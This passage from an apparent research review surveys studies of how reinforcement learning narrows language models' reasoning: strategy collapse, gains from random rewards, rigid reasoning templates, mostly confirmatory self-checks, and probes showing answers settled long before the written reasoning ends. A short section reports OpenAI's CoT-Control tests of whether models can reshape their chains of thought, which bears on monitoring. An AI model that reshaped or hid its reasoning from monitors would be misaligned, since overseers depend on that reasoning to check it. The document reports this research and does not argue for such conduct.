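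Dang and colleagues prove that this process ends with a single strategy. Their Theorem C.1 covers a model that repeatedly chooses among any number of equally good options and one bad one. With small enough updates and no penalty, the probability of a single good option approaches 1. Which option this is depends a good deal on which one leads early and on luck. The result holds for GRPO and for REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm of the same family.

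With REINFORCE, a penalty prevents the collapse, but the good options only keep the proportions they started with, so training does not restore variety the model has already lost. The proof covers a single choice, and a chain of thought contains thousands. Still, it means a model's consistent use of algebra is not evidence that algebra ever worked better for it.

### Training small models on known data

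Developers rarely publish all of a model's pretraining data, which makes it hard to tell where a strategy came from. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models on public data, including three collections of solved mathematics problems. TinyGSM has solutions written as code, OpenMathInstruct1 has code in a different format, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language. The researchers could therefore identify the format of a model's output and count how often each one appeared during reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

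The models settled on one format and nearly abandoned the rest, usually within a single pass through the training questions. Their largest gain in accuracy came at the same time. One model with 150 million parameters started with 62 percent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 percent in the TinyGSM format, and ended up writing almost entirely in the TinyGSM format. It switched from its most common format to a more accurate one, as the selection formula would predict.

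Zhao and colleagues also trained a very similar model with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in its pretraining data. It began with much the same mix of solutions, and its TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate, but reinforcement learning settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and overall accuracy fell. The researchers call this a failure of reinforcement learning. It was uncommon in their experiments, but it shows that even a fairly simple model can end up with the worse of two strategies.

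Model size also affected which strategy training selected. A model with a billion parameters, pretrained on all three collections, came to answer in ordinary language, even though, at the start, that was its rarest format and TinyGSM's was its most accurate. It finished with higher accuracy than the smaller model trained on the same data. The authors suggest that larger models are better at answering correctly in ordinary language. If so, that strategy's success rate probably rose during training, which contradicts the assumption that success rates are fixed.

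With a tenfold stronger penalty, one of the small models kept some of its ordinary-language solutions and was about as accurate on a single attempt. The models also improved by up to ten percentage points on MATH problems, which were not part of their reinforcement learning, so they had learned more than a way of writing answers to GSM8K.

### Random rewards and the Qwen models

If reinforcement learning mainly amplifies what a model already does, even a bad reward might improve its performance. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems. The researchers then trained copies with GRPO, changing only the reward.

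| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50 percent chance of reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Much of the improvement came from a single strategy. In 65 percent of its responses, the original model wrote Python code to work out the answer, then predicted the code's output because it could not run it. It was right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without it. (A table in the same paper gives the second figure as 35.0 percent, but only 28.0 fits the overall score.) After training with random rewards, the model wrote code in as many as 95.6 percent of its responses.

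The researchers also changed the strategy without training, by forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. Rewarding the model for putting its answer in the required box no longer helped when the reward also required it to avoid Python. But rewarding incorrect answers still improved its MATH-500 score under the same ban, so the use of code cannot fully explain the gains.

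With correct rewards, the use of code first rose sharply, then gradually fell as the model became more accurate in ordinary language. A related model, Qwen2.5-7B, initially wrote code in 92.2 percent of its responses but did much better without it. Meaningful rewards moved it away from code, and the problems on which it switched to ordinary language accounted for 93.9 percent of its average gain.

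Gains from random rewards are the hardest to explain, because the difference between successes and failures in the GRPO formula should average to zero. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute these gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent either way, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, because its upper limit would be 1.08, but clipping still limits how far it can fall. Random updates would therefore tend to make common tokens more common. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, though individual runs varied widely.

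Other researchers suspect that Qwen had already memorized the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of each one, compared with 3.8 percent for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on newly generated arithmetic problems, the same Qwen model improved steadily only with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make the model retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning, in which case training would have strengthened the stored responses that reasoning is supposed to replace.

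Contamination may not explain all of the improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training questions do not overlap with Qwen's known training data, and that clipping mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices. *Checking the Checkers* notes that some models outside the Qwen family have improved too, and treats the question as open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports experiments that replaced the questions with random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Even with a meaningless question and a random reward, the instruction could prompt useful behaviour, and some of the random updates reinforced that behaviour.

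All these explanations attribute the gains to the starting model, because a random reward contains no information about which strategy works. They also explain why the same spurious rewards did little for most Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested, and made some of them worse.

### Which stage of training fixes the strategy

If the starting model matters this much, reinforcement learning may not be the main source of a model's habits. One way to investigate is to give the base model more attempts and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability ρ, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − ρ)^k.

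Suppose a base model solves one problem 20 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better on one attempt at mathematics, programming and visual problems, but base models overtook them as attempts increased. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, success on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256,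 the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model could solve. For 24 of 25 problems, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of thought. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes good reasoning paths more likely without adding new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's reasoning can add them. Their comparisons used fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and other researchers report that longer training extends what a model can solve. In an experiment with a rewrite grammar, training produced new procedures.

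The penalty's effect on variety is also less settled than the theory implies. Yue and colleagues found that adding the penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty helped preserve success over 64 attempts.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) identified between 5 and 15 recurring kinds of reasoning step in each reasoning model. They also found directions in the base model's activations that could induce the same steps. They then built hybrids in which the base model wrote the text and, wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which kind of step to induce.

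For models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76 percent of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model, with interventions on only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. In ablations on two of the models, choosing the kind of step at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent. For models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, the hybrids closed only 11 percent of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues infer, much as Hu and colleagues did from their survey, that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, and add that fine-tuning can teach new ones. They acknowledge that their method may instead be worse at finding what fine-tuning changes.

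Du, Tang and colleagues followed these changes over time in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), using 13 copies of a small Qwen model saved during a single GRPO run. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into components that people can often interpret, and applied the same one to every copy so that they could track each component.

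About 86 percent of the strengthening of components happened in the first 50 training steps. Most of it affected layout, such as breaks between reasoning steps and the markers around an answer. Under strict grading, which required the right answer in the right format, artificially strengthening the same components in the original model raised its score from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the trained model. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored, so most of the early improvement came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read.

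When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps, accuracy with the format ignored rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, so reasoning did improve, but more slowly than layout. They also tested a related model on 29 problems that it had solved only after training. The untrained version solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that, in arithmetic, training with outcome rewards changed the probabilities of different outputs but not the model's internal representations of its errors.

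For many released models, the narrowing happens before reinforcement learning begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. It studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released copies from every training stage. The "Think" version lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning, then regained a little during reinforcement learning. The "RL-Zero" models, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, kept 93 percent.

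The researchers removed the chains of thought and compared only the final answers, so these figures do not measure reasoning strategies directly. Some of the lost diversity was also in wrong answers, which are not worth keeping, and the RL-Zero models were far less accurate than Think on GSM8K. Dang and colleagues did examine the reasoning itself, by sampling 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem from a small Gemma model at different points in its fine-tuning. They found that the sequences of arithmetic operations became less varied as fine-tuning went on.

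Fine-tuning may therefore account for most of the narrowing in a model like Olmo 3 Think, but the model's habits may still have originated in reinforcement learning. The 2.3 million reasoning examples in its fine-tuning data came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both trained with reinforcement learning. If rewards established a strategy in those models, Olmo could have learned it by imitation before its own reinforcement learning began.

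## Fixed reasoning templates

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure water using imaginary jars of different sizes. In one practice problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same formula solved every practice problem. Luchins then gave people jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18. The formula still works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but it is much easier to fill the two smaller jars (15 + 3 = 18). Most people who had done the practice problems used the long formula, while almost everyone without that practice used the short one.

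Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. The old formula can also fail completely. For example, Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012), in *Mind the Trap*, gave people jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6. The formula gives 9, but 14 − 8 gives 6. When Luchins put 98 schoolchildren under time pressure, only three solved a problem of this kind. Even people looking for another solution keep starting with the wrong part of the old one, according to *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*.

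*Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) reported that more practice makes the effect worse, much as longer training made Adams's rats keep pressing the lever. A warning can help, but not always. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", over half of them used the simplest method on the remaining problems. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues, 2023) studied 39 programmers who habitually wrote inefficient code although they knew the better alternative. Changing the colours of their code editor did not get them to switch, even when combined with an instruction to forget their earlier solutions.

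A reasoning template is a fixed order of reasoning moves that a model follows across many different problems. A sound general method can also have a fixed order, but a good solver drops it when the problem or the instructions require something else. Luchins's formula was a sound method for the practice problems, but it became a template when people used it on a problem that needed only one addition. To find a template in a reasoning model, researchers therefore need to test whether the usual approach persists, as a habit would, on problems where it is wrong or wasteful.

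### The stages of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found the same four stages in DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought on tasks as different as mathematics and harmful requests.

R1 begins with a problem definition, where it restates the question and usually ends by noting what it has to find. It then breaks the problem into parts and works through them to an interim answer. The researchers call this the bloom cycle, and it is usually the longest cycle. Next come reconstruction cycles, which often open with "wait" or "alternatively". In each one, R1 reconsiders something from the bloom cycle and may reach a new interim answer. In the final decision, it typically writes that it is confident and gives its answer.

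One school-level problem asks for the total amount of fiber in a robe that needs 2 bolts in blue and "half that much" in white. R1 restates the question, halves 2 to get 1, and adds 2 and 1 to get 3 bolts. It then reconsiders three times what "half that much" might refer to, and reaches 3 each time. On harder problems, some of the later cycles try new approaches.

To check their description, the researchers had GPT-4o label the stages in 400 chains of thought, 100 from each of four tasks, and then inspected the labels. R1's problem definitions were about the same length in every task, and so were its final decisions. Most of the difference in length came from the reconstruction cycles.

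This is modest evidence for a template. GPT-4o worked from a list of the four stages, so it was unlikely to find a different structure. Restating a problem, solving it, reconsidering the solution and answering is also a sensible general method. The robe problem is more suggestive, because R1 went through the whole sequence for a sum that takes one line. Even if the sequence is a template, reinforcement learning may not have produced it. Marjanović and colleagues note that DeepSeek probably filtered R1's fine-tuning examples heavily, and corrected some of them, so that they showed particular patterns of reasoning.

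The CogTest benchmark tests for a broader range of recurring habits. In *Towards Understanding the Cognitive Habits of Large Reasoning Models*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 16 habits associated with good human problem-solvers, such as persisting and striving for accuracy, and gave 16 models 25 tasks for each habit. Another language model then searched each chain of thought for a sentence that showed the habit, so CogTest counts habit-like statements. Because the researchers chose tasks that suited each habit, a model that showed the habit may simply have been responding well to the task. They did not test whether the habit persisted on tasks where it was useless.

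### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a test closer to Luchins's in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They altered well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer applied, producing 84 competition mathematics problems and 80 puzzles.

One of the puzzles is based on Fibonacci's rabbits. In the original, a newborn pair takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so there is always just one pair. A model without long reasoning correctly concluded that the population would stay constant. A reasoning model considered the literal reading but rejected it as trivial, took the infertility to be temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle, much like Luchins's, is to measure 3 gallons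 with jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons, which only requires filling the 3-gallon jug.

The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length, in some cases the same model with its thinking mode turned off. They collected 16 responses to each problem. Another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judged whether they showed an understanding of the altered conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the puzzles, counting only responses that passed this check.

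| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1 | 69.4 |

With thinking turned on, Qwen3-32B showed that it understood the conditions in 96 percent of responses, up from 84 percent, but its accuracy among those responses fell by almost half. This is like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it knows is now bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost unaffected, so long reasoning does not always have this effect.

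To examine how responses went wrong, Jang and colleagues also divided the reasoning into paragraphs and measured whether each was more similar to the solution of the original problem or the altered one. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40 percent of the paragraphs resembled the original solution, and then it dropped sharply. In wrong responses, this share grew as the reasoning went on, because the models often started on the altered problem and then reverted to the familiar original.

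When the researchers stopped the drift early by cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on altered AIME problems rose from 33 to 54 percent, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 75 to 31 percent. The model needed longer reasoning to solve many of the originals. OpenAI's o4-mini, by contrast, did better on the altered mathematics problems when it reasoned for longer.

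Training with outcome rewards may contribute to the problem. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with a simple reward for right answers, scored 47 percent on the altered AIME problems, while the Qwen model it started from scored 63 percent. Each figure has a margin of error of seven or eight points, and the gap was smaller on altered MATH problems. Jang and colleagues did not isolate which part of the training was responsible.

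A more basic weakness of the mathematics results is that three of the six altered problems printed in the paper have faulty reference answers. In one, the task is to find every x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the reference answer includes −1, which makes the denominator zero. A model that correctly excluded −1 would be marked wrong. The puzzle results are more convincing, though all 80 puzzles are variations on ten ideas. The results also depend on which responses are counted. When all are counted, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 38 percent on the puzzles and its non-reasoning counterpart scored 30 percent, because QwQ-32B understood the conditions more often.

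### Riddles with the trick removed

All of those models date from early 2025 or before. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in June 2026 with newer models and with people. In one of their riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The explanation is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day.

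The researchers made 30 such pairs. Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times, and 100 people answered six items each.

| | Original riddles (% correct) | Altered riddles (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 |

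Models had looked for a trick in 91 percent of their wrong answers to altered riddles. People often made the opposite mistake, taking genuine riddles too literally.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than people on both kinds of riddle, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got fewer than half of the altered riddles right. GPT-5.4, however, did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Gemini's progress still suggests that the scores Jang and colleagues reported in 2025 are a poor guide to the best current models.

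Two features of the design limit the comparison. All nine models ran with thinking mode off and gave a one-sentence explanation, so the experiment tested how they quickly choose an approach, not extended reasoning. People also saw three riddles of each kind in one sitting and could notice that some had no trick, while the models answered each riddle in a separate conversation.

### Telling a model to reason differently

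If a model follows a template because nobody has asked for anything else, an instruction should be enough to change it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks that test whether models can change how they write their reasoning. Each task combines a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence.

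The 13 reasoning models tested followed the instruction in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of their chains of thought. They had often understood it, because their chains of thought included remarks that they were failing to comply, yet they continued to fail.

In two families of open models, larger models complied somewhat more often, though the improvement tapered off at the largest sizes. But the score of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. This was an RL-Zero model, a type that kept most of the variety of its answers in Karouzos and colleagues' study, so a model can apparently keep that variety and still lose the ability to change its reasoning on request.

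The fall during training fits the idea that rewards make a way of reasoning harder to change, but there is also a simpler explanation. An outcome reward doesn't encourage writing in lowercase, so a model's ability to do it may weaken from lack of use. The instructions also concern the style of the reasoning more than its strategy. A model that cannot stop using capital letters might still switch from trying cases to algebra when told to. People would probably also struggle to add a given word to every sentence they thought, and few would call that difficulty a habit. A better test would ask for an easy change of method, such as estimating the answer before calculating it.

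### Other explanations for the same mistakes

A model that restores the familiar version of a problem may have a template, or it may have treated the odd wording as a typing error. In one of Jang and colleagues' puzzles, a model treated the "not" in a statement that this was not a Tower of Hanoi problem as a typo. The researchers therefore added a hint that the problem contained no typing errors and must be followed as written. Three versions of this hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 33 percent to between 38 and 45 percent, far below its 75 percent on the originals. Treating odd wording as a typo therefore seems to explain only part of the failure, unless the model disregarded the hint. A good control would put equally odd conditions into unfamiliar problems. A model that also treats permanently infertile goats in a new story as temporarily infertile is correcting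 odd wording in general, whereas one that makes this change only for Fibonacci's rabbits is responding to the familiar problem.

The model may also have reasonable expectations about what users mean, since most people who type something very close to a famous riddle probably want the famous answer. Fascendini and colleagues reply that this would not change their conclusion, because the models still fail to judge whether the question's content calls for a trick. But the distinction matters for deciding whether the behaviour is a habit, because a reasonable expectation should change with new information. Researchers could tell a model that half the riddles in a set have had their tricks removed, which would also give it some of the information that people gained by seeing both kinds. A model with reasonable expectations should then look for tricks less often. If a model can repeat this fact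 but still looks for a trick every time, its behaviour is much more like that of the programmers who kept their old code.

A model might also make these mistakes by recalling the answer to a famous problem, without following a reasoning template. Fascendini and colleagues tested this by giving models the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Memory therefore probably accounts for some of the mistakes, but it does not make them inevitable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and solved three times as many of the altered ones. To separate memory from a template, researchers could write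 new problems that call for the same method as a famous type but share none of its text, and then alter those. If a model still applied the old method to the altered problems, it could not be recalling the answer.

Some models may simply be bad at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2026) reports that models often get worse at this after reinforcement learning for reasoning or fine-tuning on long chains of thought, especially when their responses are long. This could explain much of the CoT-Control result. It is a less convincing explanation for the rabbits and the cowboy, where the change is a fact in the problem rather than a special instruction. A control for this is an instruction unrelated to the model's method, such as ending the answer with a particular word. If a model follows that instruction but ignores one that conflicts with its usual approach, a general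 weakness at following instructions doesn't explain the failure.

None of these experiments has a control group like Luchins's, which differed from the other participants only in the practice it had done. A reasoning model differs from its non-reasoning counterpart in many ways besides practice with one method. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt at such a comparison, and gave three older, non-reasoning models long problems before problems with a shortcut. The order did not affect how many steps the models took, but each condition had only six problems. Any effect would also have come from the prompt, not from training.

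A closer copy of Luchins's experiment would give the model its practice during training. Researchers could train two copies of a small model by reinforcement learning on water-jar problems, one only on problems that the long formula solves and the other on a mixture. Both would then face jars of 15, 39 and 3 with a target of 18, in new conversations and with different wording. If only the first copy used the long formula, its training history would be the cause. The researchers could then tell it that a shorter solution exists and see whether it looks for one.

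## Checking that rarely changes the answer

When DeepSeek-R1 calculated how much fiber a robe takes, it got 3 bolts, then reconsidered the problem three times and got 3 bolts each time. These checks were confirmatory, meaning they left the answer unchanged. A corrective check turns a wrong answer into a right one. Checks can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, or one wrong answer with another. Researchers who have counted these outcomes find that reasoning models' checks are mostly confirmatory. Much of this checking may be a verification ritual, repeated whether or not it has a realistic chance of changing the answer. The counts alone can't establish that, because useful checks also confirm the answer most of the time.

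### Why a useful check usually confirms

A check can be worth keeping even if it rarely changes the answer. If a model's first answers are right 98 percent of the time, even a perfect check will correct only two of every 100.

Suppose a first answer is right with probability p. A check fixes a wrong answer with probability d and spoils a right one with probability h. On average, the check changes accuracy by

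(1 − p) × d − p × h

The first term is the share of checks that are corrective. If p is 0.98 and d is 1, this share is 2 percent. It is also 2 percent if p is 0.6 and d is 0.05, although the check then misses 19 of every 20 mistakes. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know how many answers were wrong before the check. Repeating the check lowers the share further, because a perfect first check leaves no mistakes for a second one to find.

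### Checks after a first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model produced 3,427 rollouts on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that gave a candidate final answer, and human reviewers agreed with 94 percent of a sample of its marks. The researchers treated the text between consecutive candidate answers as a reflection and compared the answers before and after it.

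Over 90 percent of reflections were confirmatory, a category that includes repeating a wrong answer. Corrective reflections usually made up less than 2 percent. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17 to 48 percent of a model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The models also reflected more often on easier problems, giving more candidate answers on MATH-500, where the best models score over 95 percent, than on AIME problems, where scores ranged from about 30 to 80 percent. A model that checked where mistakes were likely would do the opposite. This is better evidence that checking is a habit than the low correction rate is, because it compares problems where checking is more likely to find a mistake with problems where it is less likely to. But a model may do more of its checking on a hard problem before it has any candidate answer, which this count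 would not include.

The small gains still matter. When the researchers made one of the models, Qwen3-8B, stop at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. On MATH-500 it fell from 97.4 to 94.4 percent, so the number of errors more than doubled. The average drop of 3.8 points is larger than the gain from reflection in any of the eight models, so some of it probably came from the program that detected candidate answers, which sometimes stopped the model too soon.

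Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found even fewer corrections. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after giving an answer, it fixed only five failed answers, each time by changing nothing but the formatting. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong ones.

The researchers took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the reasoning after that answer and prompted the model to identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. It got 43 right. So the models could often fix their mistakes, but their usual checking did not use that ability. But the experiment included only wrong answers, and a prompt that pushes a model to find fault might spoil right ones. A fresh attempt might also have fixed some of the 62, since R1 solved 87 percent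 of the AIME problems in the study. Chen, Wu and colleagues report that a newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored itself more effectively.

The usual checks may achieve so little because models accept their own work too readily. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the checker and kept the candidate answers, prompt and decision rule the same. A model judged its own derivations sound about ten times as often as an independent checker did, which made self-checking a net loss.

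### Training on reasoning with more checks

Developers often fine-tune models on long chains of thought full of confirmatory checks, and the models improve. To find out why, Kang and colleagues collected correct chains of thought in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six copies of each chain, cut them at the first through sixth candidate answers, and had the model that wrote the chain finish each copy. They then fine-tuned two small models on each of the six datasets. Each dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most checking covered about half as many problems as the one with the least.

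Models trained on the most checking were about 4 points more accurate than models trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and later reflections for only 0.3, although the models wrote an extra 5,600 tokens of reflection per problem. The researchers suggest that repeated checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it get new problems right the first time.

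The researchers also varied the proportion of training examples that contained a corrective check, from none to all of them. After a wrong answer, the models' next candidate was right only 4 to 6 percent of the time, regardless of the proportion. The models got over half of the problems wrong, so they had plenty of mistakes to find. But the low rate can't be attributed to habit alone, because many of the problems may have been too hard for them.

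Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In two models the researchers compared before and after it, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Interrupting checks during the work

Checks on intermediate steps might be more useful than checks on a finished answer. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label each step in the reasoning of four models. Roughly a third of the steps were reflective, and the share was highest on MATH-500, the easiest set of problems. So the pattern Kang and colleagues found in checks after an answer also appears in the reasoning as a whole.

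The researchers distinguished rethinking, where a model tries another approach, from rechecking, where it verifies a result it already has. They found that 85 to 95 percent of rechecks confirmed that result.

The researchers then tried preventing rechecks. When a small classifier detected that a model was starting to recheck, the software inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking and that the model should move on. Blocking every recheck this way lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in three models, so some of the checks were useful.

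In another version, the software first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks among about 10,000 earlier ones and blocked the new one only if more than 80 percent of those 30 had been unnecessary. Average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points, while responses became 8 or 9 percent shorter. The text just before a check apparently contains some information about whether the check will help, and the models do not make full use of it. However, these accuracy differences are small, and each AIME set has only 30 problems.

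The wording of the inserted sentence mattered too. After a bare "No need to check", a model sometimes restarted the same check and could keep repeating it in a loop. This looks like a habit, but rechecking might be reasonable, because the inserted sentence gave no reason to skip the check and appeared in the model's own reasoning.

Other redundant checks are easier to prevent. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* that checks which only affirm earlier work tend to begin with a word, such as "Wait", that the model had given a fairly low probability. When they reran a model from the same point, it sometimes checked and sometimes continued with the solution. Blocking "wait" whenever its probability was low shortened the responses of five models by 8 to 19 percent, with almost no change in accuracy.

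The tendency to check is therefore weak at any one of these points, but it can still produce a lot of checking over a long response. A model with a 20 percent chance of checking at each of 50 points will check about ten times.

### Probing for changes of mind

All these studies judge a check by what the model writes, but a check might settle a doubt the model never writes down. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for such doubts inside DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as they answered multiple-choice questions.

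As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate classifier that learns to predict something from them. Probes that used the activations of a single token did little better than chance here, so the researchers used an attention probe. This probe combines the activations of all the tokens so far using learned weights, then converts the result into a probability for each of the four options. They trained it on responses cut off at random points to predict the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

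A probe can show that the activations contain information about the eventual answer, but not that the model has finished deciding. The researchers compared the probe with two other methods. In forced answering, they cut off the reasoning and made the model answer at once. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and report which answer, if any, the first model had settled on.

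On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, long before the reader could predict the answer. For example, when R1 had to explain the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability above 90 percent throughout, while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The contrast between the two tests was clear for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS.

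The researchers used this to stop the reasoning early and take the option the probe rated most likely as the answer. Stopping R1 on MMLU-Redux once the probe reached 95 percent confidence cut token use by 68 percent and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80 percent threshold halved token use and kept the same share of accuracy. Most of what R1 wrote on the easy questions was therefore not needed to choose an answer.

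Turning points (backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations) were a partial exception. In 215 of R1's 522 responses to MMLU-Redux questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout. These responses had 2.0 turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. On one question about Python code, R1's reasoning first pointed to an answer that would be right in an older version of Python. When the reasoning mentioned the difference between versions, the probe's prediction changed along with the written answer.

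Turning points were about twice as common when the model was less certain, but they still occurred when it seemed sure all along. This is weaker evidence than the paper's abstract suggests when it states that turning points occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in belief. Boppana and colleagues also tested whether individual turning points happened close to a jump in the probe's prediction, and the results were mixed. For R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as at other times on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before the jumps. The results also depended on how many steps counted as close. Turning points therefore seem to occur in response to uncertainty in general, but not reliably in response to a particular change of mind.

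### Errors planted in the reasoning

If a model's checks respond to mistakes, adding a mistake to its reasoning should produce more checks. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine open models at five points in their reasoning and changed the text in one of seven ways, including adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, an unrelated Wikipedia passage or a correct step written by another model. The interrupted model then continued from the altered text eight times.

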